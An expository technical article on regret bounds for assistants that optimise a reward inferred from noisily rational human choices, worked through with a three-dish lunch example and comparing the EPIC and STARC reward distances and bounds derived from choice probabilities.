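# Regret Bounds for Acting on an Inferred Reward under Noisily Rational Human Models

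## The problem and the terms the bounds use

A regret bound for acting on an inferred reward is a guaranteed limit on the value a person loses when a machine optimises an estimate of their reward function instead of the true one. A reward function is a numerical score for how good each option is for that person. The machine estimates it by watching the person choose, then optimises the estimate on their behalf. This procedure is the core of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour, and a version of it is widely used to train language models on human comparisons. Most of this work assumes that people are noisily rational, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) describe in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* as taking higher-value actions with higher probability. People still make mistakes under this assumption, but the more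 value a mistake loses, the less often they make it.

### Three lunches and an assistant

Suppose a person chooses curry, noodles or salad for lunch every day. An assistant records 20 lunches and then takes over the ordering. The person's true reward, R*, is 0.92 for curry, 0.41 for noodles and 0 for salad. The assistant has no access to these numbers, so it computes an inferred reward, R̂, from its record of eight curries, nine plates of noodles and three salads. From then on it orders whatever R̂ ranks highest.

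A policy is a rule for acting. "Order noodles every day" is one, and so is the person's own habit of picking each dish with some probability. In a sequential task, where each action changes the situation the person faces next, a policy assigns probabilities to actions in every state. The value V of a policy under some reward function is the total reward it collects on average. Regret compares two values:

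Regret = V(π*, R*) − V(π̂, R*)

Here π* is the best available policy under R*, and π̂ is the policy the assistant chose with R̂. Both terms use the true reward. If the assistant orders noodles, the person loses 0.92 − 0.41 = 0.51 per lunch. If it orders curry, regret is zero, however wrong R̂ is about the other two dishes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, score reward inference by normalised regret. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, add up regret over many rounds and call the total the best-response distance.

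Regret measures loss relative to the policy π*, called the comparator. Choosing a different comparator can change the regret considerably. Suppose the person, choosing without the assistant, eats curry half the time, noodles 30% of the time and salad 20% of the time. That habit earns 0.58 per lunch on average, so the noodle-ordering assistant's regret against it is only 0.17 per lunch, and an assistant that always ordered curry would have negative regret. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) guarantees that, for rewards linear in known features, the learner does as well as the person it imitates. Guarantees that use the person's own behavior as the comparator are weaker but easier to prove.

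### How a noisily rational person chooses

The standard formula for noisy rationality is Boltzmann choice:

P(a) = exp(β R*(a)) / Σ exp(β R*(b)), with the sum over all options b

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices favour better options. At β = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With β = 1, the canteen rewards give exactly the 50%, 30% and 20% choice rates described above.

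For two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R*(a) − R*(b))))

The probability of the person's choice depends on the rewards only through their difference. When the person compares two whole trajectories, their total rewards replace R*(a) and R*(b).

Both formulas are instances of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. For example, if the odds of choosing curry over noodles are five to three, adding salad to the menu doesn't change them. If no option has probability zero, the axiom implies that each choice probability is proportional to a positive weight, and writing the weight as exp(β R*) gives Boltzmann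 choice.

Boltzmann choice can also be derived from a model of where the noise comes from. In L. L. Thurstone's theory of 1927, each option has a fixed scale value plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the largest sum. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reviews the earlier finding that this process obeys Luce's axiom when the disturbances are independent draws from a double exponential distribution. Some other distributions also work for choices between pairs, but Yellott proved that only the double exponential works once the experiment includes choices among three options. Boltzmann choice over a menu is therefore a much more specific claim than "people sometimes err". Here β is the inverse of the disturbance's spread. The axiom also has consequences that look wrong for real diners. For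 example, if the canteen opens a second, identical curry counter, the axiom implies that curry's share rises from one half to two thirds.

Ziebart and colleagues extended the idea to sequences of actions. Of the many distributions over paths that match the average features of a set of demonstrations, they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the features require. In a deterministic environment, the resulting probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. An older model applies the exponential one action at a time, to the action value Q*(s, a), which is the reward of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The two models differ when, for example, two of three equally good routes from A to B begin along the same road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the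 probability evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. On held-out trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the path model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven and the action model's matched 77.3%, a small but statistically significant difference.

Both models are called Boltzmann rationality, as is a third, which Ghosal and colleagues use for demonstrations. The third replaces Q* with a "soft" action value, calculated on the assumption that later behaviour is also noisy and with a bonus for randomness. Anyone judging a sequential bound has to know which model it assumes, because the logarithm of a ratio of path probabilities gives a difference in total reward, while the logarithm of a ratio of action probabilities gives a difference in action values, soft or otherwise.

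### What the mistakes reveal

The table gives the expected number of times, in 100 choices between two options, that a person picks the worse one.

| β | Rewards differ by 0.5 | Rewards differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 38 |
| 2 | 27 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.005 |

At β = 2, an observer can estimate the gap from the number of mistakes. Twelve mistakes in a hundred choices give odds of 88 to 12, and the logarithm of those odds divided by β is very nearly 1. Twenty-seven mistakes give a gap of about 0.5 by the same calculation. At β = 10, a hundred choices contain no mistakes about half the time when the gap is 0.5, and almost always when it is 1, so a run without mistakes identifies the better option but not the size of its advantage. At β = 0.5, the gap is also hard to estimate, because the expected counts are 44 mistakes for a gap of 0.5 and 38 for a gap of 1, and chance alone moves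 such a count by about five in either direction.

In the canteen, knowing which dish is best would be enough. When the assistant must weigh risks or trade one good against another, it also matters how much better one outcome is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example. A safe action leads to a reward of 0, and a risky action leads with equal probability to a win, worth some positive amount, or a loss of 10. A person who compares outcomes without noise prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whatever the win is worth. But the risky action is better only if the win is worth more than 10. Wins of 5 and 15 therefore produce identical preferences but opposite best actions, and noiseless comparisons between those outcomes can't distinguish them, however many are collected. Noisy comparisons can, because a person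 would mistakenly reject a win of 5 more often than a win of 15.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result for a person who is still learning and whose average regret approaches zero over time. Such a person may choose the best action immediately and never try another. Every reward function that ranks this action highest then fits the observed choices, and in the worst case any method of inferring the full reward accumulates error in proportion to the number of rounds. An assistant can still achieve low regret by copying the person's previous action, since its total regret is then at most one unit more than the person's. Boltzmann choice with a fixed β avoids this inference problem because every option keeps a positive probability. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, describe a separate effect in which uncertainty in the decision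 problem the person faces makes preferences easier to identify, even if the person decides optimally.

β cannot be inferred from the mistakes because choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing observable. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. They instead estimate it in a calibration phase where the person pursues a reward the experimenters already know. On a single menu with a separate reward for each dish, using the wrong positive β scales every inferred reward gap by the same factor and does not change the ranking.

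### From a record to an estimate

Maximum-likelihood estimation selects the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable. In practice one minimises the average of −log P(aᵢ) over the recorded choices aᵢ, where P is the choice model with a candidate reward plugged in. When each option has its own free reward, the solution makes the model's probabilities equal to the observed frequencies, here 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Inverting the Boltzmann formula then gives the reward differences:

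R̂(a) − R̂(b) = (1/β) log(p̂(a) / p̂(b))

where p̂ is the observed frequency. Adding a constant to every reward leaves all choices unchanged, so the analyst has to pin the level down somehow. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards. Setting salad to zero is simpler here, and with β = 1 it gives an R̂ of 0.98 for curry, 1.10 for noodles and 0 for salad. The assistant orders noodles and the person loses 0.51 a day. The record behind this error is not a freak, since over 20 lunches noodles will outnumber curry about one time in eight.

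The inversion fails if some dish never appears in the record, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. So the guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for this estimator covers only the error incurred after the person has tried every action.

### Distances between choice distributions

The true choice probabilities for curry, noodles and salad are p = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the estimated ones are q = (0.40, 0.45, 0.15). The likelihood ratio p/q is 1.25 for curry, 0.67 for noodles and 1.33 for salad. "Likelihood ratio" can also mean the ratio of two options' probabilities within one distribution. Under p, the ratio of curry to noodles is 1.67, and its logarithm is the true reward gap of 0.51. Proofs in this area use both ratios, sometimes within a few lines of each other.

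| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, TV | half the sum of absolute differences between p and q | 0.150 |
| KL divergence, KL(p‖q) | Σ p log(p/q) | 0.0475 |
| KL divergence, KL(q‖p) | Σ q log(q/p) | 0.0500 |
| Chi-square divergence, χ²(p‖q) | Σ (p − q)²/q | 0.0917 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Here that event is "the person eats noodles", which has probability 0.30 under p and 0.45 under q.

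KL divergence is the average log likelihood ratio, and its value depends on which distribution the average is taken under. Hong and colleagues average under the human's distribution, since the data come from it. This order also requires the assumed model to give some probability to everything the human does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues average under the inferred distribution, which penalises an estimate for favouring options that are poor under R*. The two values above are close, but they need not be. If the 20 lunches had included no salad, KL(p‖q) would be infinite and KL(q‖p) would still be finite. Maximum likelihood uses the first order, because it minimises the average of −log P, which equals the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the model plus a constant that does not depend on the reward.

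Chi-square divergence is the variance of the likelihood ratio p/q for samples drawn from q. It squares the difference between p and q before dividing by q, so it grows quickly when something common under p is rare under q. It is always at least as large as the KL divergence with p and q in the same order.

Pinsker's inequality connects the first two quantities:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

In the example, the right-hand side is √(0.0475/2) = 0.154, just above the actual total variation of 0.150. Swapping p and q in the KL gives 0.158, which is also a valid bound. The inequality is useful because likelihood methods control KL, while regret arguments depend on how far individual probabilities can be off. Because of the square root, halving the bound on total variation requires reducing the KL to a quarter. There is no general inequality in the reverse direction, since KL(p‖q) is infinite whenever q gives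 zero probability to an option that has positive probability under p, even if the total variation is small.

### The chain from data to regret

A regret bound joins these pieces in a fixed order. A finite number of choices gives estimated choice probabilities, the probabilities give reward differences, and the differences determine which policy looks best and hence the regret. In the canteen, 20 lunches give an estimate of 0.40 for curry, whose true probability is 0.50. After taking logarithms, noodles appear to lead curry by 0.12 when they actually trail it by 0.51. The assistant therefore chooses noodles, and the person loses 0.51 in reward. An error in a probability has a larger effect on the logarithm when the option is rarer. The estimate for salad is off by only 0.05 and the one for curry by 0.10, yet the error in the logarithm is 0.29 for salad and 0.22 for curry.

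The chain can fail in three places. First, with too little data, the estimated probabilities are wrong, as they were here, and more lunches would correct them. Second, the optimised policy may pick something outside the record. If the canteen adds ramen, the assistant has to extrapolate from the other dishes, and the possible error depends on coverage, meaning how much weight the data give to what the policy does. Third, there may be misspecification, a difference between how the person chooses and the model the assistant assumes. If the person took noodles on so many days because the curry queue was long, a record of 20,000 lunches would give the assistant a very precise estimate of the wrong reward.

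## Bounding regret by the error in the reward

The last step, from an error in the reward to lost value, is the easiest to bound because the argument does not depend on what caused the error. Whether the cause is a short record, an unfamiliar dish or a faulty model of the person, the error is a difference between the inferred and true reward functions.

### The basic inequality

Write D = R̂ − R* for the error in the inferred reward. Let a* be the best option under R* and â the best under R̂. Substituting R* = R̂ − D into the regret gives

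Regret = R*(a*) − R*(â) = D(â) − D(a*) − [R̂(â) − R̂(a*)]

The bracket is the lead that the chosen option holds over the truly best one under R̂. It cannot be negative, because â maximises R̂, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger:

Regret ≤ D(â) − D(a*) ≤ max D − min D

If |D| ≤ ε for every option, the range max D − min D is at most 2ε, and so is the regret.

In the canteen, D is 0.06 for curry, 0.69 for noodles and 0 for salad. The assistant chose noodles when curry was best, so the bound is 0.69 − 0.06 = 0.63. The bound leaves out the inferred lead of noodles over curry, 0.12, and subtracting it gives the true loss of 0.51. Regret comes from overrating the chosen option relative to the best one, and an error that both options share cancels.

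Nobody knows a* in advance, so in practice the bound has to use the range of D, which is 0.69 here. The 2ε version gives 1.39, twice as much, but only because the analyst happened to fix salad's inferred reward at zero. Lowering every inferred reward by 0.35 changes no choice, but the errors then run from −0.35 to 0.34 and 2ε falls to about 0.69. It is therefore worth choosing the constant that makes ε smallest before quoting ε.

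The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose curry is worth 0.6 and noodles 0.4, and the assistant infers 0.5 for both, so that ε = 0.1. If it breaks the tie in favour of noodles, the person loses 0.2, which is exactly 2ε. The loss can also come close to the bound without a tie. If the assistant infers 0.499 for curry and 0.501 for noodles, it chooses noodles, and the loss is still 0.2 against a bound of 0.202.

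The inequality also gives a condition for zero regret. An option more than 2ε worse than the best one can never have the highest inferred reward, so if the best option leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, the assistant must choose it. Curry leads noodles by 0.51, so the assistant would have chosen curry under any inferred reward within 0.25 of the truth for every dish.

The proof uses only the fact that â scores at least as high as a* under R̂, so it works for any other comparator. When the comparator is the person's own habit of 50% curry, 30% noodles and 20% salad, the average of D is 0.24 and the bound is 0.69 − 0.24 = 0.45. The actual regret is 0.17. If the optimiser finds an option up to δ short of the best under R̂, the bound grows by δ.

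### Sequential decisions and the horizon factor

In a sequential task, let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one. If R̂ is within ε of R* on every step, the two values of any single policy differ by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). Applying the basic inequality to whole policies then gives

Regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

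*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves both steps, the second for any two policies where the chosen one has at least as high a value under R̂ as the other. The bound is 40ε when γ = 0.95 and 200ε when γ = 0.99. An assistant that faces the tie between curry and noodles every day and always breaks it the wrong way has regret exactly equal to this bound.

How much the factor 1/(1 − γ) matters depends on how often the task gives rewards. If every step gives a reward between 0 and 1, a policy's total discounted reward can reach 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is a fraction 2ε of that maximum whatever the horizon. But if the task gives a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the total cannot exceed 1, and at γ = 0.99 the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below 0.005.

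A sharper bound depends on where the errors are. Value is linear in the reward, so the same algebra gives Regret ≤ V(π̂, D) − V(π*, D), where the error on each transition is weighted by how often the two policies make that transition. The bound is therefore small if the errors lie in places that neither policy visits, but it can be large if optimisation moves π̂ towards places that the data never covered.

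### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma expresses the regret of a sequential policy as a sum of losses from single actions. Let V*(s) be the value of behaving optimally from state s, which is the largest Q*(s, a) over actions a. Along any trajectory, the sum of γᵗ[V*(sₜ) − γV*(sₜ₊₁)] over all steps collapses to V*(s₀), because each later term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Subtract the discounted rewards that π̂ collects on that trajectory and average over its trajectories. Given sₜ and aₜ, the average of the reward plus γV*(sₜ₊₁) is Q*(sₜ, aₜ) by definition, so

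V(π*, R*) − V(π̂, R*) = E[ Σ γᵗ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) ], with states and actions drawn from π̂

This is an equality. Each term is the value that one action would lose if the assistant acted optimally afterwards. The average is over the states that the chosen policy visits, which may not be the states where the person was observed.

Suppose the curry counter is closed on one day in five, at random, and on those days the assistant orders salad when it should order noodles. Each mistake reduces the reward by 0.41. With γ = 0.9, the total regret is 0.2 × 0.41 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.82.

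The lemma suits models in which the person's choices reveal action values, such as Boltzmann choice applied to Q*. Suppose the estimate Q̂ is within ε of Q* for every state and action, and the assistant takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state. Then the basic inequality limits each term to 2ε, so the total is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

Using the lemma this way gives an unnecessarily loose bound when the error is in the reward. An error of ε per step in the reward can produce an error of ε/(1 − γ) in the optimal action values, which allows a loss of 2ε/(1 − γ) in each state and, after summing, 2ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this bound is a hundred times the one from comparing whole policies. A squared horizon factor in a published bound may therefore come only from the method of proof, so it is worth checking.

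### Why raw distance misleads

Everything so far measures the error by subtracting one reward from the other, and this can go badly wrong in both directions.

Suppose the assistant infers 100 times the true rewards, or 92, 41 and 0. The error for curry and the range of D are both 91, but the assistant still orders curry, so the regret is zero. Now suppose the person barely cares about lunch, with true rewards of 0.0092, 0.0041 and 0, and the assistant infers the same numbers with minus signs. No error exceeds 0.02, yet the order of the dishes is reversed and the assistant orders salad every day. The basic inequality still holds because the regret is only 0.0092, but that is the largest regret possible with these rewards. Absolute regret means little unless the reward has a fixed scale, and choices alone don't determine that scale when β is unknown.

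Adding a constant c to every reward is also harmless in an endless task, since it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, take from work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. Pick any function Φ of the state and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

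The added terms cancel along the trajectory and leave only −Φ(s₀), which no policy can influence. Suppose γ = 0.99 and Φ is 1,000 inside the canteen and 0 outside. The shaped reward adds 990 for walking in and subtracts 1,000 for walking out on the next step. Discounting that later step reduces the 1,000 to 990, so the two terms cancel. The original and shaped rewards differ by up to 1,000 but rank all policies identically. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.

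If the environment is fixed, changing how the reward depends on the next state also leaves the ranking of policies the same, provided the expected reward for each state and action does not change. This is called S′-redistribution. For example, suppose ordering "chef's choice" brings curry or noodles with equal probability. A reward of 1 for curry and 0 for noodles is then worth the same as 0.5 for either, because the policy controls only what it orders. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

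Two rewards can share a best policy and still rank the other policies differently. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that learns the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A while it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

One could repair the basic inequality by measuring the error from R* to the nearest reward equivalent to R̂, since the chosen policy is optimal for every such reward. Gleave and colleagues tried a distance built on this idea, but their search for the nearest equivalent reward was inaccurate and slow. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, their approximation put a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, and one set of comparisons took 31 hours. Converting each reward to a standard form first and then comparing the results takes less computation.

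### EPIC

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is Gleave and colleagues' own distance. It removes potential shaping, then scale.

To remove shaping, choose a distribution over states and another over actions. Draw two states S and S′ independently from the first and an action A from the second, and compute

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

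If shaping raises the potential of s′, the first term rises by γ times that amount and the second falls by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The third term cancels the potential of s in the same way, and the last term removes any remaining constant. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same C(R).

To remove scale, draw transitions from a coverage distribution, compute the Pearson correlation ρ between C(R*) and C(R̂) over those transitions, and set

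EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The canteen has only one state, and with uniform weights on the dishes the first step just subtracts the average reward. The correlation between the true and inferred rewards is then 0.77 and the distance is 0.34.

The regret bound compares the optimal policies of the two rewards:

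Regret ≤ 16 K ‖R*‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

‖R*‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K, which measures coverage, is large enough that K times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability of that transition under π* or π̂ at any time step. The proof first bounds regret by 2K/(1 − γ) times the average absolute error in the reward under the coverage distribution. For the standardised rewards, this average is at most twice the EPIC distance. Undoing the standardisation multiplies the bound by at most 4‖R*‖₂, so the constant is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16.

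These constants are large. In the canteen, K is 3, because a policy that always orders one dish chooses it three times as often as a uniform distribution would, and ‖R*‖₂ is 0.58. The bound for a single lunch is about 9, although the worst possible order has a regret of only 0.92. The distance would have to fall below about 0.03 for the theorem to rule out even the worst dish. K can be much larger in larger tasks, since a uniform coverage distribution guarantees only that K is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions. Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution lowers K, but the guarantee fails if the distribution also leaves out transitions that the optimised policy will make.

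Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show this last danger. In a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal, their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured how far Mirage and several learned rewards were from the true reward under three coverage distributions, then trained policies on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

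| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
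| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards have the same order by distance in every column, and that order broadly matches the returns. But Mirage has the smallest distance under random moves and is practically indistinguishable from the true reward under expert moves, yet the policy trained on it is about as bad as any in the table. Reporting only the distance would not reveal this problem. The theorem still holds, because a policy that heads for the mirage makes transitions that the expert almost never makes, so K is enormous or does not exist.

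The regret proof also depends on EPIC being equal to a distance between standardised rewards. Skalse and colleagues point out that this holds only when the coverage distribution is the same one used to remove shaping, which requires the two states of a transition to be independent. Consecutive states in a recorded run are not independent, so the distances in the table are useful measurements, but the proof does not justify using them in the bound.

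### STARC

STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also use the environment's dynamics. There are three steps.

1. Canonicalise the reward with a linear map that removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One such map takes any fixed policy π, computes its value V^π(s) from each state, and replaces the reward by the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′), where S′ is the next state that the environment actually produces. The result is the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is than following π at that step.
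2. Divide by the size of the result under some norm, unless it is zero. This removes scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, for example with the ordinary Euclidean norm.

Skalse and Abate state their results on misspecified human models using a version in which the first map minimizes the Euclidean length and the final distance is halved, so that it runs from 0 to 1. For a single menu, this version again subtracts the average reward, and the canteen distance is 0.34, the same as under EPIC with uniform weights. The two distances differ in sequential tasks, where EPIC can count a difference that the dynamics make irrelevant.

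The regret that STARC bounds is broader than the loss from replacing π* by π̂. Take any two policies π₁ and π₂ with V(π₂, R̂) ≥ V(π₁, R̂), so that moving from π₁ to π₂ looks like an improvement, or at least no loss, under the inferred reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant U for which every such pair satisfies

V(π₁, R*) − V(π₂, R*) ≤ U × [max V(π, R*) − min V(π, R*)] × d(R*, R̂)

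where d is the STARC distance and the maximum and minimum run over all policies. They also prove a lower bound. There is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair loses at least L times the same product. Both constants depend on the environment and on the version of the distance, but not on the rewards. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

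The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, and the assistant may never use either of them, so a large STARC distance does not prove that the optimised policy is bad. Suppose R̂ is 1 for curry, 0 for noodles and 0.5 for salad. An assistant that fully optimises R̂ orders curry and has no regret. The STARC distance is still positive, because moving from noodles to salad would increase R̂ but lower the person's true reward by 0.41. A large distance is a warning about partial optimisation, or about cases where curry is unavailable.

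The theorems prove that U and L exist but don't give their values, which have to be worked out for each case. For a single menu, the two standardised rewards lie 2d apart in Euclidean length, and the probability vectors of any two policies lie at most √2 apart, so the loss under the standardised true reward is at most 2√2 × d. Multiplying by the length of the centred true reward, which is 0.65 in the canteen, gives a bound of 0.62 per lunch. The actual loss is 0.51. With n options, the length of a centred reward is at most √n/2 times its range, so U = √(2n) works for every reward on the menu. For three dishes, U is 2.45, which limits the loss to 83% of the range, while the actual loss is 56%. Multiplying the inferred rewards by 100 would leave all of these numbers unchanged, but the bound obtained by subtracting the raw rewards would rise to about 109.

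Skalse and colleagues have two objections to EPIC. The first is that its regret bound is proportional to ‖R*‖₂, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same, for example if the reward is large on transitions that never occur. They prove that in any environment, some pairs of rewards have an EPIC distance close to zero but the worst possible regret relative to the range of values. This objection is sound if relative loss is what matters, and the example of the person who barely cares about lunch suggests that it usually is. The second objection is that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already conceded that EPIC lacks a lower bound, noting that no distance can give one in arbitrary environments, because in some of them actions make no difference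 and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment first.

In practice, STARC distances correlate moderately better with regret than EPIC does. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Replacing the Euclidean norm in the STARC distance with a sum of absolute values raised its correlation to 0.873.

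### Choosing a distance, and the cost

For a single menu, or wherever the two rewards have the same scale, the range of D is simple and hard to improve on. EPIC is suitable when the assistant will work in an environment whose dynamics are unknown or may change, provided the coverage distribution includes what an optimised policy might do there. STARC is better when the environment is fixed and the result should show how much of the available value is at risk. A derivation can leave R* as a symbol, but measuring any of these distances requires knowing R*, which is possible only in benchmarks and simulations. For real use, Gleave and colleagues suggest carefully fitting a proxy reward once, bounding its distance from R*, and adding that bound to the distance between the proxy and each new estimate. By the triangle inequality, the sum bounds the new estimate's distance from R*.

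EPIC takes little compute, since it only has to evaluate the two rewards on sampled states and actions. In the task with the moving point, the full comparison took less than two hours and a rougher version took 17 seconds. In a small environment, one can compute STARC exactly, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. In a large one, the usual approach is to train a neural network to estimate the value of a fixed policy under each reward, and then to sample transitions. That requires access to the environment or a simulator, and the estimates can be poor. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, where the true distance is 0, and 1.71 between the reward and its negative, where the true distance is 2. They think the overestimate for the shaped copy probably comes from noise, which accumulates because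 the calculation sums absolute values. The estimates still put the five rewards in the expected order, so one could use them to pick the best of several candidates, but a regret bound computed from them would be far too high for a good reward.

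## Bounding regret by the distance between choice distributions

The bounds so far depend on the error in the inferred reward, which nobody can observe. Predicted choice probabilities are easier to check because an observer can compare them with the person's actual choices. If the person chooses according to the Boltzmann model, the error in these probabilities bounds the regret directly.

### Regret as a log likelihood ratio

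As before, p is the person's true choice distribution and q is the one that R̂ implies under the same β. The formula that turned observed frequencies into inferred rewards also relates p to the true rewards:

R*(a) − R*(b) = (1/β) log(p(a)/p(b))

Now let a be the best option a* and b the assistant's choice â:

Regret = (1/β) log(p(a*)/p(â))

This likelihood ratio compares two options under p, and in the canteen example it gives the same loss of 0.51 as before. If the person would pick the assistant's dish a tenth as often as the best dish, the regret is 2.3/β, regardless of the other dishes on the menu.

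Choices alone determine rewards only in units of 1/β. The canteen's choice rates imply a loss of 0.51 if β is 1 and 0.051 if β is 10. An analyst who knows only that β is between 0.5 and 2 can conclude only that the loss is between 0.26 and 1.02. Ratios of losses don't depend on β because it cancels.

Ghosal and colleagues saw a related effect in simulations. When they assumed a β that was too low, the inferred reward had a higher mean squared error than with a fitted β, but the regret was about the same. They attribute this to a constant shift in the rewards, though the change of scale that a wrong β causes could also explain it.

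### From total variation to regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive a regret bound from this identity in the proof of their Proposition 4. Suppose the total variation distance between p and q is at most δ, so that no option's probability differs by more than δ between them. Therefore

p(â) ≥ q(â) − δ

p(a*) ≤ q(a*) + δ ≤ q(â) + δ

The last step holds because â has the highest inferred reward and hence the highest inferred probability. Substituting both lines into the identity gives, whenever q(â) > δ,

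Regret ≤ (1/β) log[(q(â) + δ)/(q(â) − δ)]

If δ is as large as q(â), the person may almost never pick the assistant's dish, and the bound is infinite.

In the canteen, δ is 0.15 and the inferred probability of noodles is 0.45, so the bound is log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. The true probability of noodles is 0.30, which equals the lower limit in the denominator. The bound is loose only because the numerator uses the upper limit of 0.60 for curry, whose true probability is 0.50.

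The paper's final form replaces q(â) by the number of options, m. The largest of m probabilities is at least 1/m, and the bound falls as q(â) rises, so for δ < 1/m

Regret ≤ (1/β) log[(1 + mδ)/(1 − mδ)]

This version needs less information but is often much weaker. For the three dishes it gives 0.97, more than the 0.92 the person would lose by eating salad. The assistant computed q, so it has no reason to use 1/m instead of q(â). If a delivery service offers 1,000 dishes, the inferred favourite has a probability of 0.3, and δ = 0.001, then the bound based on q(â) is 0.007/β, while the bound based on 1/m is infinite.

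The runner-up's inferred probability, q₂, gives a tighter bound. If the assistant is wrong, a* is some option other than â, so its inferred probability is at most q₂ and the numerator becomes q₂ + δ. For the canteen this gives log(0.55/0.30) = 0.61. No tighter bound is possible given only q and δ, because moving probability δ from the favourite to the runner-up produces a true distribution with exactly that regret. The regret is zero if the favourite leads the runner-up by at least 2δ.

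A less direct way to bound regret is to bound the error in every reward first and then apply the basic inequality. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in another proof that the largest reward error is at most 2/(βκ) times the largest probability error, where κ is the smallest probability that either distribution gives to any option.

| Bound for the canteen, with β = 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual regret | 0.51 |
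| Favourite and runner-up | 0.61 |
| Favourite only | 0.69 |
| Number of options | 0.97 |
| Error in every reward, then the basic inequality | 4.0 |

The last bound is so large because κ is 0.15, salad's inferred probability, even though salad is neither the best dish nor the one the assistant orders. The direct argument requires accurate probabilities only for those two dishes, which determine the regret.

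The regret can equal the bound when R̂ rates two options equally and the assistant picks the worse one. Suppose the person picks curry 60% of the time and noodles 40%, and R̂ rates them equally. Then q(â) is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, so the bound is log(0.6/0.4)/β = 0.41/β. If the assistant orders noodles, the regret equals this bound. The regret also equals the version of the bound with m when q is uniform over m options and p is the same as q except that probability δ is shifted from the assistant's choice to one other option.

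When δ is much smaller than q(â), the bound is approximately 2δ/(β q(â)), so it grows in proportion to the error in the probabilities and is larger when β is small. With two options and δ = 0.01, regret is at most about 0.004 when β = 10 and about 0.4 when β = 0.1, where the person chooses almost at random.

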